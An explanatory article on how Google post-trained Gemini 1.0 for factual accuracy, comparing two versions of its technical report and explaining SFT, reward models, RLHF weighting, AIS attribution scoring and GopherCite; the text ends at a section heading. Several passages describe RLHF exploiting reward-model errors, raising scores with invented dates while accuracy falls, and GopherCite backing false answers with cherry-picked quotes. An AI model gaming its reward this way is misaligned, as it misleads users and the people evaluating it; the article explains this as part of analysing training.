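# Gemini 1.0: its post-training and its tuning for factual accuracy

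## Gemini 1.0 and the two versions of its report

Gemini 1.0 is a family of AI models that Google announced on 6 December 2023. The models accept text, images, audio and video as input and produce text and images. The main public source on them is Google's technical report *Gemini*, dated the same day. It describes how Google trained the models, lists their scores on many tests, and briefly describes how Google tuned them to be helpful, safe and factually accurate. Google later expanded the report, and the two versions differ most in their accounts of this tuning.

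The family comes in three sizes. Google built Ultra, the largest, for highly complex tasks. Pro performs less well than Ultra but costs less and responds faster, and Nano is small enough to run on a user's own device. Nano has two versions, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Google made both by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate larger ones. Google gives no parameter counts for Ultra and Pro.

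Google's report gave the most emphasis to Ultra's exam results. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Google reported a score of 90.04 percent, just above the 89.8 percent that the benchmark's creators estimated for human experts. The score depended on the test method. Ultra generated 32 chains of reasoning for each question and gave the answer they agreed on if enough of them did. Otherwise, it gave its single most likely answer. Without this vote, and with five worked examples in the prompt, Ultra scored 83.7 percent, below the 86.4 percent that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. A model can also pass exams and still invent facts, a problem Google acknowledged in the report's conclusion when it called for more research on "hallucinations" to make the output of language models "more reliable and verifiable".

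### From predicting text to answering questions

Google trained the models in two phases, starting with pre-training. Software breaks a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the error is about 0.7 if the probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Google pre-trained Gemini on web documents, books and code, as well as images, audio and video.

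This measure of error does not take truth into account. The most probable continuation is usually true when the training text repeats a fact often, but when the fact is rare or missing, the model still has to produce a next token, and a name or date of the right kind will look probable whether or not it is correct. The result is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact, as fluently as the rest of its answer.

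The second phase is post-training, which is all the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Google calls it instruction tuning in the 6 December 2023 version of its report (the December report). It has two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, the model learns to reproduce example answers to given prompts. The error measure can be the same as in pre-training, but the data is a much smaller, carefully chosen set of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. People cannot rate every answer produced during training, so engineers first train a reward model, a separate model that learns from human ratings to score how good an answer is.

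Google's example of a fact-seeking question, "Who is the prime minister of India?", can illustrate the sequence. The sketch below describes the general method and is not a record of Gemini's training.

- After pre-training alone, the model may well continue with another question, because the web is full of quizzes and lists of questions.
- For SFT, a person writes the answer. In December 2023 this was Narendra Modi. The model trains on the question and answer together, and after many thousands of such pairs it answers questions instead of extending the list.
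- To build the reward model, raters compare two answers from the tuned model, say one that names Modi and one that names his predecessor, Manmohan Singh, and they mark the better one. From many such comparisons the reward model learns to assign a number to any answer, including answers that nobody has rated.
- In RLHF the tuned model generates new answers to the question, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability toward the answers with high scores.

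The rating step is this procedure's weak point for factual accuracy. A rater who does not check facts may prefer a confident wrong answer to one that admits ignorance. The reward model will then learn the same preference, and RLHF will push the tuned model toward confident errors. A developer who wants accuracy therefore has to deliberately build it into the example answers and the ratings, and Google reported doing so for Gemini.

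### The text of December 2023

The December report describes this work near its end, in a chapter on responsible deployment. The chapter covers the assessment of possible harms, then policies, evaluations and "mitigations", the steps Google took to reduce harm, which include tuning. Sections 6.4.2, on instruction tuning, and 6.4.3, on factuality, together fill less than two of the 23 pages before the references.

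Section 6.4.2 is only four paragraphs long, and the first two cover the general recipe. In them, Google names SFT and RLHF as the components, stresses data quality over quantity, and mentions a reward model that scores helpfulness, factuality and safety separately. The other two paragraphs cover harmful text such as hate speech or dangerous advice.

In Section 6.4.3, Google lists three behaviors on which it focused its tuning: staying faithful to a source in the prompt (attribution), answering accurately when the prompt contains no source, and acknowledging that a question cannot be answered (which Google calls hedging). Google describes its method in one sentence, saying that it assembled SFT data for the purpose and applied RLHF. A small table compares Gemini Pro with and without this tuning. Google gives no such comparison for Ultra, its most capable model, or for Nano.

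Google treated the text as provisional. In a footnote to a sentence about responsible deployment in the introduction, it said it planned to add details "ahead of the general availability of the Gemini Ultra model". The deployment chapter opens with a similar promise of an upcoming report. Neither passage mentions tuning by name, although the deployment chapter includes the sections on tuning.

### The expanded text

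The expanded text (the revised report) is version 2 of Google's *Gemini* (2023), posted on 2 April 2024 to arXiv, a public repository for research papers. The citation uses the year of the first version. Google kept the title and most of the material on architecture, training hardware and benchmarks, and added a section 6 on post-training between the evaluations and the chapter on deployment. This section explains SFT, reward models and RLHF as separate steps and reports how tuning affected particular abilities, including work in other languages, image understanding and coding. The steps aimed at harmful requests stay in the chapter on deployment, now section 7.

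The new section also relies on a distinction between two tuned variants of the family that is absent from the main text of the December report. The revised report describes Gemini Apps models, which are for Google's consumer assistant, formerly Bard, and Gemini API models, which developers access through Google AI Studio and Vertex AI.

In the revised report, Google moved factuality to section 5.1.6, among the evaluations. In December, that section number covered comparisons in which human raters chose between two models' answers. Google kept the three behaviors, put accuracy without a source first, limited the discussion to its API models, and changed some of the result figures. More importantly for readers interested in method, the section omits Google's December statements that it had curated SFT data for these behaviors and applied RLHF, and that the results involved no search or other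 tools. Google now presents factuality there as a property it measured, and the comparison between tuned and untuned versions is the main remaining sign of the training.

| Matter | December report | Revised report |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the tuned models | Instruction-tuned Gemini Pro and Ultra | Gemini Apps models and Gemini API models |
| General account of tuning | 6.4.2, among the mitigations | Section 6, with the methods in 6.3 |
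| Tuning against harmful text | Second half of 6.4.2 | 7.3.2 |
| Factuality | 6.4.3, among the mitigations | 5.1.6, among the evaluations |
| Statement of how Google tuned for factuality | One sentence in 6.4.3 | None in 5.1.6 |
| Responsible deployment | Section 6 | Section 7 |
| Model card (a standard summary of a model's properties and limits) | Section 6.5 describes cards for internal use | Ultra's card is in appendix 10.1 |

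The revised report also shows that at least some of the December results came from models that Google would later call API models. Both versions give Ultra 74.4 percent on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. The December version marks this as the score of an instruction-tuned model, while the revised version attributes it to a post-trained API model. Both versions also give Ultra 77.8 percent on VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, but only the revised one identifies the model as a tuned API version and adds that Ultra scored 74.5 percent after pre-training alone.

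Google also made smaller edits. In the passage on pre-training data, for instance, Google first called data quality "critical" to a strong model, then changed this to "an important factor" in the revision. A quotation from "the Gemini report" can therefore be accurate for only one of the two versions.

### Dating the changes

The December report is dated 6 December 2023. Google posted version 1 on arXiv later that month, before the section on post-training existed, and posted version 2, which includes that section, on 2 April 2024.

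It is less certain when Google replaced the December text on its own site. The copy there, Google's *Gemini*, now has the expanded introduction with the two variants. Its copyright notice is dated 2025, so Google has changed the file since April 2024, but the notice doesn't show when the expanded text first appeared. An update in early 2024 would fit the footnote about Ultra, but this is unconfirmed.

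The wording of the revised report narrows the range of possible dates a little. The report describes Google's assistant as "formerly known as Bard", a name Google dropped in February 2024. It also describes Gemini Advanced, the version of the assistant with access to Ultra, as already in use, but says that the API version of Ultra "will be available" to developers. Google therefore probably wrote these passages after it had opened Ultra to consumers and before it had opened it fully to developers. If no expanded text appeared before April, Google kept the promise in its footnote for developers but was late for users of the assistant.

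The main text of the report that Google published in December 2023 refers to Gemini Pro and Gemini Ultra, sometimes with the label "instruction-tuned", and describes no separate variants for the assistant and for developers. Accounts that date the split between Apps and API models to that month are mistaken. The error is easy to make because arXiv shows the latest version by default but keeps the original date, and the usual citation gives the year as 2023 whichever version the writer has read.

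According to the revised report, Google's own testers and outside groups examined a "December 2023 Gemini API Ultra" checkpoint, a saved state of a model at one point in its training. A model of the kind that Google later sold to developers did exist in December, as the matching benchmark scores also suggest. But the checkpoint's label doesn't support the earlier date, because it comes from the later text, and in December Google had not yet told readers that it tuned one variant for its assistant and another for developers.

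## How Gemini 1.0 was tuned after pre-training

Section 6.3 of the revised report has the fullest account of the tuning, covering both the Gemini Apps and Gemini API models. In it, Google describes four stages: collecting prompts, SFT on example answers, training a reward model on ratings, and RLHF. The December report has much less detail on method, but it includes several statements about balancing helpfulness, accuracy and safety that are missing from the revised report.

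### The four stages

The first stage is collecting prompts that represent real use. Google defines a prompt as the user's latest message plus any earlier turns of the conversation, and the datasets cover both single questions and longer exchanges. Google names three sources: data created by vendors, data licensed from third parties, and "synthetic approaches", which usually means model-generated text. Every later stage uses the same prompts. People or models write answers to them, raters judge answers to them, and reinforcement learning trains the model on them. A type of question missing from the prompts therefore gets little direct attention later. For example, if few prompts are unanswerable, the model gets little training in responding that a question can't be answered.

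The second stage is SFT. A human expert writes the target answer, or a model generates it and a human revises or reviews it "in some cases", which implies that some model-written answers went into training without a human check. If such an answer contains an invented date, training on it slightly encourages the model to invent dates. Google also used data analysis tools to keep the examples varied. For instructions that software can check more easily than most factual claims, such as a word limit, it generated synthetic examples and edited the responses until they complied.

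The third stage trained a reward model on feedback from raters, who compared candidate answers to the same prompt and also judged single answers. Google says it used comparisons because, for many capabilities, choosing between answers is easier than writing an ideal one. The ratings covered creativity, safety, factuality and other criteria. Google found that the usefulness of the ratings depended greatly on which prompts it chose and how it sampled the candidate answers. For example, if every candidate answer to a factual question gives the same wrong year, the reward model learns nothing about the year from comparing them.

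The fourth stage is RLHF. According to the model card for Ultra, Google applied SFT to checkpoints from late in pre-training and used the result as the starting point for both the reward model and RLHF. Because the reward model and the model it scores have a common origin, they probably share many gaps in knowledge. A rater who looks up the facts can add information that neither model has.

Google describes RLHF as a loop in which reinforcement learning "continually pushes the boundaries" of the reward model, while evaluation and new data improve the reward model. The reward model needs updating because it is only reliable on answers like those raters have already judged. For example, it might learn from early ratings that answers with exact dates tend to be better. RLHF would then produce more exact dates, some of them invented, and scores would rise while accuracy fell. Raters who check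 the new answers would mark the invented dates down, and engineers would retrain the reward model on those ratings. The first version couldn't have learned to penalize invented dates, because it had seen few answers containing them.

It is unclear how much of this feedback came from people. The text describes human raters, but the caption to Google's diagram of the process refers to "human-AI feedback" without explaining the AI's role.

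### What the December text adds

In December, Google said that it chose the mix of tuning data by experimenting on smaller models. It measured the trade-off between helpfulness (such as instruction following and creativity) and harms, and found that the results "generalize well to larger models", but published no figures. The results may generalize less well for factual accuracy than for style, because a small model stores fewer facts. A share of "I don't know" examples that suits a small model could make a large one decline questions it could answer correctly.

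Google also reported that data quality mattered more than quantity, especially for larger models. It considered it critical to balance the reward model's training data between examples where the better answer was "I cannot help with that", for safety reasons, and examples where the better answer was a helpful one. Too many examples favoring refusal would teach the reward model to score refusals highly regardless of the request, while too few would lead it to favor answering dangerous requests.

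Google's most specific statement about Gemini 1.0's post-training was that its reward model was "multi-headed" and that training it involved a weighted sum of "reward scores" for helpfulness, factuality and safety. In a multi-headed reward model, a single network processes the prompt and the answer, and several small output layers, called heads, each produce a separate score.

Only the December text names the three scores and the weighted sum. The revised report's sections on post-training and safety mitigations say only that Google's recipes balance multiple objectives, including creativity, factuality and safety. Ultra's model card still mentions changes to the architecture to support "multi-objective reward models for RLHF", and nothing suggests that Google had changed the method.

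### The standard formulas

Google names neither the loss it used for the reward model nor its reinforcement learning algorithm. The two formulas below are textbook forms, and Google's own may have differed. The usual loss for a reward model trained on comparisons is:

L = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the rater preferred, y₂ is the other answer, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference in scores into a probability that a rater prefers y₁. When the scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons, which raises the scores of preferred answers relative to the others. The loss depends only on differences between scores,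 so adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged.

This loss can't directly use the other feedback Google collected, judgments of single answers. Those need a different loss, such as the squared error between the predicted and actual ratings.

RLHF then maximizes an objective of this form:

J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

In this formula, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model after SFT, and E is the average over prompts and π's answers. The KL term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π's probabilities have drifted from those of π₀, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If training has made an answer ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23. This limits how far the model can exploit errors in the reward model. *Reinforcement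 Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which describes experiments on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, used a penalty of this kind, but Google does not describe one for Gemini.

### Turning three scores into one

RLHF requires a single number for each answer, so a reward model with three scores needs a rule for combining them. That rule can determine whether the model learns to bluff. In the invented example below, a user asks for the birth year of an obscure person. One answer confidently gives an unsupported year, and the other admits that it doesn't know.

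| Answer | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Total with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, unsupported year | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Admission of ignorance | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The ratings are the same in both cases, but the confident answer scores higher overall with the first set of weights and the admission scores higher with the second. Safety doesn't affect the result because both answers have the same safety score. The confident answer scores 0.5 higher on helpfulness and 0.7 lower on factuality, so it comes out ahead whenever the weight on helpfulness is more than 1.4 times the weight on factuality.

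Reinforcement learning magnifies the difference. In theory, the model maximizes the objective above by multiplying each answer's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model after SFT gave only these two answers, equally often. It would end up giving the confident answer 89 percent of the time with the first weights and 18 percent with the second. Google has not published its weights or a value for β.

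Published experiments support the point that fixed weights matter. *Safe RLHF* (2023) tested seven of them, multiplying a harm score by a number between 0.01 and 100 and subtracting the result from a helpfulness score. Multipliers of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one objective at the other's expense. Multipliers of 1 and 2 still did worse than the paper's own method, which adjusts the weight during training, but this result deserves some caution because the comparison served to promote that method. The experiment also concerned harm, not accuracy.

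*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used separate reward models for factuality, relevance and completeness. When the researchers left one of the three out of training, the corresponding reward dropped sharply, and the model did not pick up the missing quality from the other two. Relevance and completeness also appeared to compete with each other. However, the researchers measured the drop with a reward model's score, which is only a proxy for an actual fact-check.

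Objectives don't always conflict this strongly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* fixed the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, then raised the weight on a third reward meant to capture user satisfaction. It found that the objectives mostly aligned, with some tension between safety and user satisfaction.

Weights also mean little unless the scores have similar ranges. If factuality scores varied only between 0 and 0.1 while helpfulness scores varied between 0 and 1, factuality would have little effect on the total even with a weight of 0.5. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) combined four rewards in a weighted sum and kept the weights on comparable scales so that no component dominated.

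*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the weighted sum as the simplest way to combine scores, but says it can let helpfulness outweigh safety. One alternative it gives is to maximize helpfulness while requiring a minimum safety score. A similar minimum of 0.5 for factuality would rule out the confident answer in the example, whatever the weights. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) describes several other methods, including Meta's combination of separate helpfulness and safety rewards for Llama 2, and a method that maximizes the lowest of the scores. The admission would win under that last method because its lowest score is 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the confident answer.

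Google's three scores include a separate one for factuality, which is useful because an engineer could change its weight alone. An engineer following the guide could not, because the guide counts accuracy as part of helpfulness and the absence of hallucination as part of safety.

All of this assumes that the weights combine the final scores, and Google's sentence leaves that open. The weights may instead combine the training losses of the three heads:

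L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃

In that case, the weights determine how strongly each kind of rating shapes the shared network. A larger weight on factuality would probably make the factuality head more accurate, but it would not determine how RLHF balances factuality against helpfulness. Google would need a second rule for that, and it describes none. The phrase "reward scores" fits the first reading, while the statement that the sum was used "to train" the reward model fits the second. Both readings can be true at once. The reward model in *Pragma-VL* (2026) produces separate scores and a weighted total, and a single joint loss trains them all.

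### Comparison with PaLM 2

In the December report, Google measured the overall result by comparing tuned Gemini Pro with a model from PaLM 2, its previous family of language models. The PaLM 2 model was text-bison@001, the version Google offered to developers. Human raters saw both models' answers to the same prompt, without knowing which model had produced which, and chose the better one.

| Criterion | Share of comparisons won by Gemini Pro | 95 percent confidence interval |
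|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 65.0% | 62.9% to 67.1% |
| Instruction following | 59.2% | 57.6% to 60.8% |
| Safety | 68.5% | 66.0% to 70.8% |

Google does not give the number of comparisons, but if the judgments were independent, the width of the confidence intervals implies roughly 2,000 for creativity, 3,600 for instruction following and 1,400 for safety. The preference for Gemini Pro is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

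However, the table is weak evidence about the tuning. Gemini Pro and PaLM 2 also differed in their pre-training, and better pre-training could have produced part of the advantage. The table also has no row for factuality, although Google named it as one of the three scores in its reward model. The revised report omits these win rates.

### Safety data from policy text

Google gave much more detail about how it made its safety data than about how it made its factuality data. In December, it listed about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech and dangerous advice. Policy experts and engineers wrote queries likely to draw out harmful answers, or had a language model write them from keywords. Google then ran Gemini on the queries, compared the responses side by side, and created more SFT examples for the areas where Gemini did badly.

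To produce many good answers, Google adapted Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model revises its own answers to fit a set of written principles. Google used variants of its content policy as the principles. The model revised its responses based on the policy text and chose between several candidates. Google used the results as SFT examples, so human writers had less to write.

The revised report adds that different types of query got different policy text, and that for controversial subjects such as elections, the text encouraged the model to stay neutral. Google also collected answers from people. It had the model reason step by step about policy concepts instead of learning from individual harmful examples, so that a fix for one pattern of harmful queries would carry over to others. Text-only safety examples proved ineffective for harmful queries that combined text and images,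 so Google had to build separate datasets for those. It also added safety comparisons to the reward model's data.

It is hard to judge how well this worked. In December, Google said that for Gemini Pro the recipe dealt with a majority of the harmful text cases it had identified, with no "perceptible decrease" in helpfulness, but it gave no numbers. In the corresponding section of the revised report, Google omits this claim and calls the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness "a critical challenge".

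Safety and accuracy overlap in places. Google's December list of harms included "providing medical advice", which the revision narrowed to "providing ungrounded medical advice", meaning advice without support. In another of Google's examples, a user asks for a credible-looking web page stating that the Earth is flat. An earlier version of Bard, based on PaLM 2, wrote the page. Gemini declined, explained that the claim is false, and suggested clear disclaimers in case the page was satire.

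Revision against a policy could work here because the model already had the relevant fact. It could not supply a date the model had never learned, since a policy can require accuracy without containing the answer. Google does not say that it used this method for its factuality data.

### The design of the factuality test

The December report has one experiment meant to isolate the effect of tuning for accuracy. Google compared two instruction-tuned versions of Gemini Pro, one with no "factuality-focused adaptation" and one from the final stage of tuning. This is a stricter test than comparing the final model with a raw pre-trained one. Neither version had search or other tools, so looking things up can't explain the gains.

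Google ran both versions on three sets of prompts, one for each behavior. For the factuality set, which consisted mainly of closed-book questions, human annotators fact-checked every response. For the attribution set, annotators checked each response against the sources in the prompt and scored it with AIS. For the third set, an automatic system measured whether the versions hedged correctly. The final version did better on all three sets.

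This comparison is much better controlled than the one with PaLM 2, because both versions were Gemini Pro. But they may have differed in other ways. Google does not say whether the final version had also received more tuning of other kinds, which could have affected the results.

The test also can't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF, because the final version included both. Separating them would require two more versions of the model, one with only the factuality SFT and one with only the factuality RLHF. Without those versions, it's unclear whether the gains came almost entirely from imitating good example answers or mostly from the reward model's factuality score.

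Google made part of such a comparison for questions about images. According to the revised report, raters preferred a Gemini Apps Pro model tuned with SFT and RLHF to one tuned with SFT alone, by an average of 0.223 (±0.06) on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. Google published no equivalent comparison for factuality. The image result doesn't show whether RLHF made the model more accurate, because a rater may well prefer an answer that a fact-checker would reject.

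The final model also combined all three behaviors. If it made fewer errors on the factuality set, it may have learned to recall facts more reliably, or it may have learned from the hedging examples to decline questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

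## Attribution to sources given in the prompt

Attribution means making only claims that a source in the prompt supports. In December, Google said that when a user instructs Gemini to write something "that should be fully attributed to a given context", the model should be as faithful to that context as possible. In slightly weaker revised wording, Google now describes a response "grounded to a given context" and says it aims to ensure this faithfulness in its API models.

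In both versions, the requirement depends on the instruction. A user who pastes in an article and asks for general background may welcome facts from elsewhere. If the user asks for a summary of the article alone, adding those facts is an error even if they are true. OpenAI calls such errors closed-domain hallucinations.

Google names four kinds of task, and the likely errors differ from one to the next:

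- **Summarizing a source the user provides.** The model may add a fact it learned in training.
- **Citing snippets.** The user supplies a question and several short passages, and the model has to link its claims to the right passages. A correct claim can still carry the wrong citation.
- **Answering questions from a long text, such as a book.** The model may miss the relevant passage and fill the gap from memory.
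- **Turning a source into something else,** such as an email based on part of a meeting transcript. The model may add a deadline that nobody at the meeting agreed to.

Gemini 1.0 could take in 32,768 tokens, or very roughly 25,000 English words, so most books would not fit whole. Google tested whether Ultra could find information across that length by placing pairs of keys and values at the start of a long filler text and asking for one of the values. Ultra gave the right value 98 percent of the time. This task is much easier than answering a question about a book, because the model only has to find an item and repeat it.

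### How AIS defines support

Google scored attribution with AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources). *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) bases this measure on whether a reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement.

When a statement depends on the conversation around it, a rater has to expand it into a full statement before applying the test. Rashkin and colleagues call this expanded paraphrase an explicature. In the paper's main example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system answers that he was 25, which the rater expands to "George Harrison was 25 when 'Wonderwall Music' came out." The source gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. These dates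 imply his age, so the answer passes even though the source doesn't state it.

Under the full definition, a sentence is attributable if it meets four conditions:

1. The system provides an identified source, P, along with the sentence.
2. A reader can tell what the sentence means in its context.
3. The expanded form is a complete statement, not a question.
4. A "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, that the expanded statement is true according to P.

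The fourth condition leaves room for judgment. Rashkin and colleagues give an example in which a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a system says that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but a rater also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, so differences in background knowledge can affect the ratings.

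The third condition excludes some sentences that emails in Google's task may contain. For example, AIS does not cover "Could you send the figures by Friday?" because it is a question, even though it may contain a deadline that is not in the transcript. The researchers left such cases to future work. They tested AIS on conversational answers, news summaries and descriptions of tables. Google does not explain how its annotators handled requests in emails.

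### The two-stage rating

Annotators first see the response and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and say whether they can understand all the information in the response. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at this stage, because annotators are otherwise more forgiving of vague wording. If the response passes, the annotators see the source and say whether the source supports all of that information. The response fails if even one detail is unsupported, if its wording is misleading, or if it leaves out important context.

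Nine paid, full-time annotators rated the responses in the original study. Five of them judged each response, and the majority decided the rating. On the attribution question, pairs of annotators agreed 88 to 92 percent of the time across four datasets. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. Agreement on whether a response was understandable varied more, with an alpha of 0.46 for news summaries and 0.91 for one set of conversational answers.

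Agreement with experts was lower. Two of the researchers served as the experts and rated 50 examples from each of two datasets. The annotators' attribution judgments matched the experts' 86 percent of the time for summaries and 78 percent for conversational answers, and the experts were stricter in ambiguous cases. AIS therefore suits comparisons between two models rated by the same people, which is how Google used it. The absolute score is less dependable because it partly reflects how strict the annotators are.

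The study also checked that AIS measures whether a model uses the source. A small model trained to answer questions from a document scored 88 percent, while a version that was never given the document scored 25 percent.

Published AIS scores are easy to misread because the original study defines AIS as the share of *understandable* responses that the source supports. One small model scored 82.6 percent, but annotators could understand only 43 percent of its responses, so only about 36 percent of all its responses were both understandable and supported. Google gives a single AIS figure for each version of Gemini Pro and does not say whether it is a share of understandable responses or of all responses.

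### A worked example

The following invented source has three sentences:

> The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. Workers completed it in 1889. It served as the entrance to that year's World's Fair.

Suppose that a user asks for a one-sentence summary based only on this text, and two models respond:

> **Summary A:** The Eiffel Tower in Paris dates from 1889, when it served as the entrance to the World's Fair.
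>
> **Summary B:** The Eiffel Tower in Paris dates from 1889, when it was the tallest structure in the world and served as the entrance to the World's Fair.

Both summaries pass the first stage, because a reader can understand them without the source. In the second stage, the annotator puts "according to the source" in front of each one. Summary A passes because the source supports all of it. Summary B fails because the source doesn't mention the tower's height, even though the tower was the tallest structure in the world in 1889.

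Summaries written by people also add facts that the source doesn't contain. Rashkin and colleagues also rated the reference summaries in a dataset of news articles, which were taken from highlights written by journalists. Only 54 percent of the understandable ones could be attributed to their articles. One said that Blackpool's football team was at the bottom of its league, which the article did not mention. The journalist probably assumed that sports readers knew the standings. A developer who used such summaries as SFT examples would train the model to add outside facts.

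### Google's result

Gemini Pro scored much higher on attribution with factuality tuning than without it.

| Report | Without factuality tuning | Final version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| December report | 40.2% (37.9% to 42.4%) | 59.7% (57.2% to 61.9%) | 19.5 points |
| Revised report | 40.2% (37.9% to 42.5%) | 60.0% (57.6% to 62.1%) | 19.8 points |

The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent confidence intervals. The changes between the two reports are far smaller than these intervals, and Google does not explain the changes.

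In both versions, Google says that the accuracy of attribution increased by 50 percent. This is a relative increase. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points, from 40.2 to 59.7 percent. The share of responses with unsupported content fell by about a third, from 59.8 percent before tuning to 40.3 percent after it.

Google does not say how many responses the annotators rated. Under simple random sampling, the width of the intervals suggests about 1,700 to 1,800 ratings for each version of the model. The number of different prompts could be much smaller if Google collected several ratings or responses for each one. Again assuming simple random sampling, the true gain is probably between 16 and 23 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

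The 40 percent failure rate applies to Google's test prompts and doesn't measure how often Gemini Pro's answers about documents contained inventions in general. Google calls these prompts "challenge sets", which suggests that it chose difficult ones. It also doesn't give separate scores for the four kinds of task, so the model could have been good at summaries and poor at citations, or the reverse.

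The all-or-nothing scoring makes long responses more likely to fail. Suppose a response contains ten claims, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being supported by the source. The whole response then passes with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, which is close to Google's final score. A score of 40 percent would correspond to about 91 percent per claim. Under these invented assumptions, tuning would have reduced unsupported claims from about 9 in 100 to 5 in 100.

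Shorter responses could also explain almost the whole gain. If each claim's reliability stayed at 91.3 percent but responses shrank from ten claims to six, the pass rate would, by the same arithmetic, rise from 40 to 58 percent. Google does not report the length of the responses, so its result can't rule this out.

### GopherCite, an earlier model trained to quote

For the citation task, both versions of Google's report refer to earlier work at DeepMind, then a separate laboratory under the same parent company. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a version of the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher tuned to support each answer with a quotation. Google doesn't say that it trained Gemini in the same way, but the paper shows how such training can work and gives results for the separate steps.

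GopherCite usually gets its sources from Google Search, but it can also use a document from the user. It writes a short claim, the title of a page and a passage from that page. Software restricts the quote to exact text from the source, so the model can't invent a passage, although it can still choose a misleading one.

To start the training, the researchers showed Gopher a handful of answers in the right format and had it write tens of thousands more. Human contractors rated these, and the researchers kept about 5,000 good ones for SFT. They stopped SFT after only 60 steps of 128 examples each, to preserve as much of the original model's variety as possible. By then, about 75 percent of the model's quotes were exact, even without the software restriction.

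Raters then compared pairs of answers and marked whether each answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and *supported*, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The researchers trained a reward model on 33,242 of these rated pairs. The model's input included the quotation but not the rest of the page, which users would not see either.

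Menick and colleagues used the reward model for reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. They also used it for reranking, in which the system writes many answers to a question and shows the user the one with the highest score. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

| Method | 115 short factual questions | 121 requests for an explanation |
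|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| SFT and reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| SFT, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| SFT and reinforcement learning, best of several answers | 74.8% (best of 64) | 66.9% (best of 16) |

This separates the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning, which Google's test of Gemini Pro did not do. With one answer per question, reinforcement learning added about 10 points on both sets. The test sets were small, though, and the 90 percent confidence intervals extend 6 to 8 points on either side of each figure.

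Reranking helped more than reinforcement learning but required generating many answers to each question. Combining them worked best for explanation questions but not for short ones. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, leaving less to choose from, and that its training had included a higher proportion of explanation questions. For comparison, human-written answers with human-selected evidence scored 83.5 percent on the short questions.

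The system could also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" when the reward model scored its best answer below a threshold. When it attempted only 70 percent of the questions, more than 90 percent of its short answers and more than 80 percent of its explanations were plausible and supported.

But GopherCite could support a false answer with a good quotation. The researchers tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3 percent of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 percent truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The researchers had instructed raters to reject answers they knew to be false, but some raters still accepted answers like this one.

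The quotation format was part of the problem. Menick and colleagues point out that a true answer, such as that Red Bull *doesn't* make people grow wings, is hard to support if no page says it. The format also lets a model cherry-pick, for example by quoting one study for a claim and leaving out several that failed to replicate it.

### What AIS misses

AIS is also designed to measure whether a source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. If the Eiffel Tower source gave the date as 1899, a summary repeating that date would pass, and one that corrected it to 1889 would fail. Rashkin and colleagues state this limit explicitly and say that other measures should cover the quality of the source. AIS therefore suits a user who wants an accurate summary of a flawed document, but not one who wants to know when the tower opened.

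A response can also score well by copying from its source. In the study's test on news articles, a system that selected sentences from the article scored 99 percent, while one that wrote its own summaries scored 87 percent. Copied sentences rarely add anything unsupported, so the higher score doesn't mean the first system was better at summarizing.

A response also does not have to answer the question to pass. In one example from the study, a user asked what era the British Invasion in music took place in, and the system listed some of the bands involved. Annotators passed the answer because the source supported it, and their instructions told them to ignore relevance.

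These gaps matter more when a developer trains a model for attribution. A reward for support alone would favor short, safe answers that stick closely to the source's wording, even if they are useless. Google's separate reward for helpfulness should have counteracted this. But Google reports no helpfulness scores for the responses in its attribution test, so it's unclear whether the model became more faithful without becoming less useful.

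### FACTS Grounding

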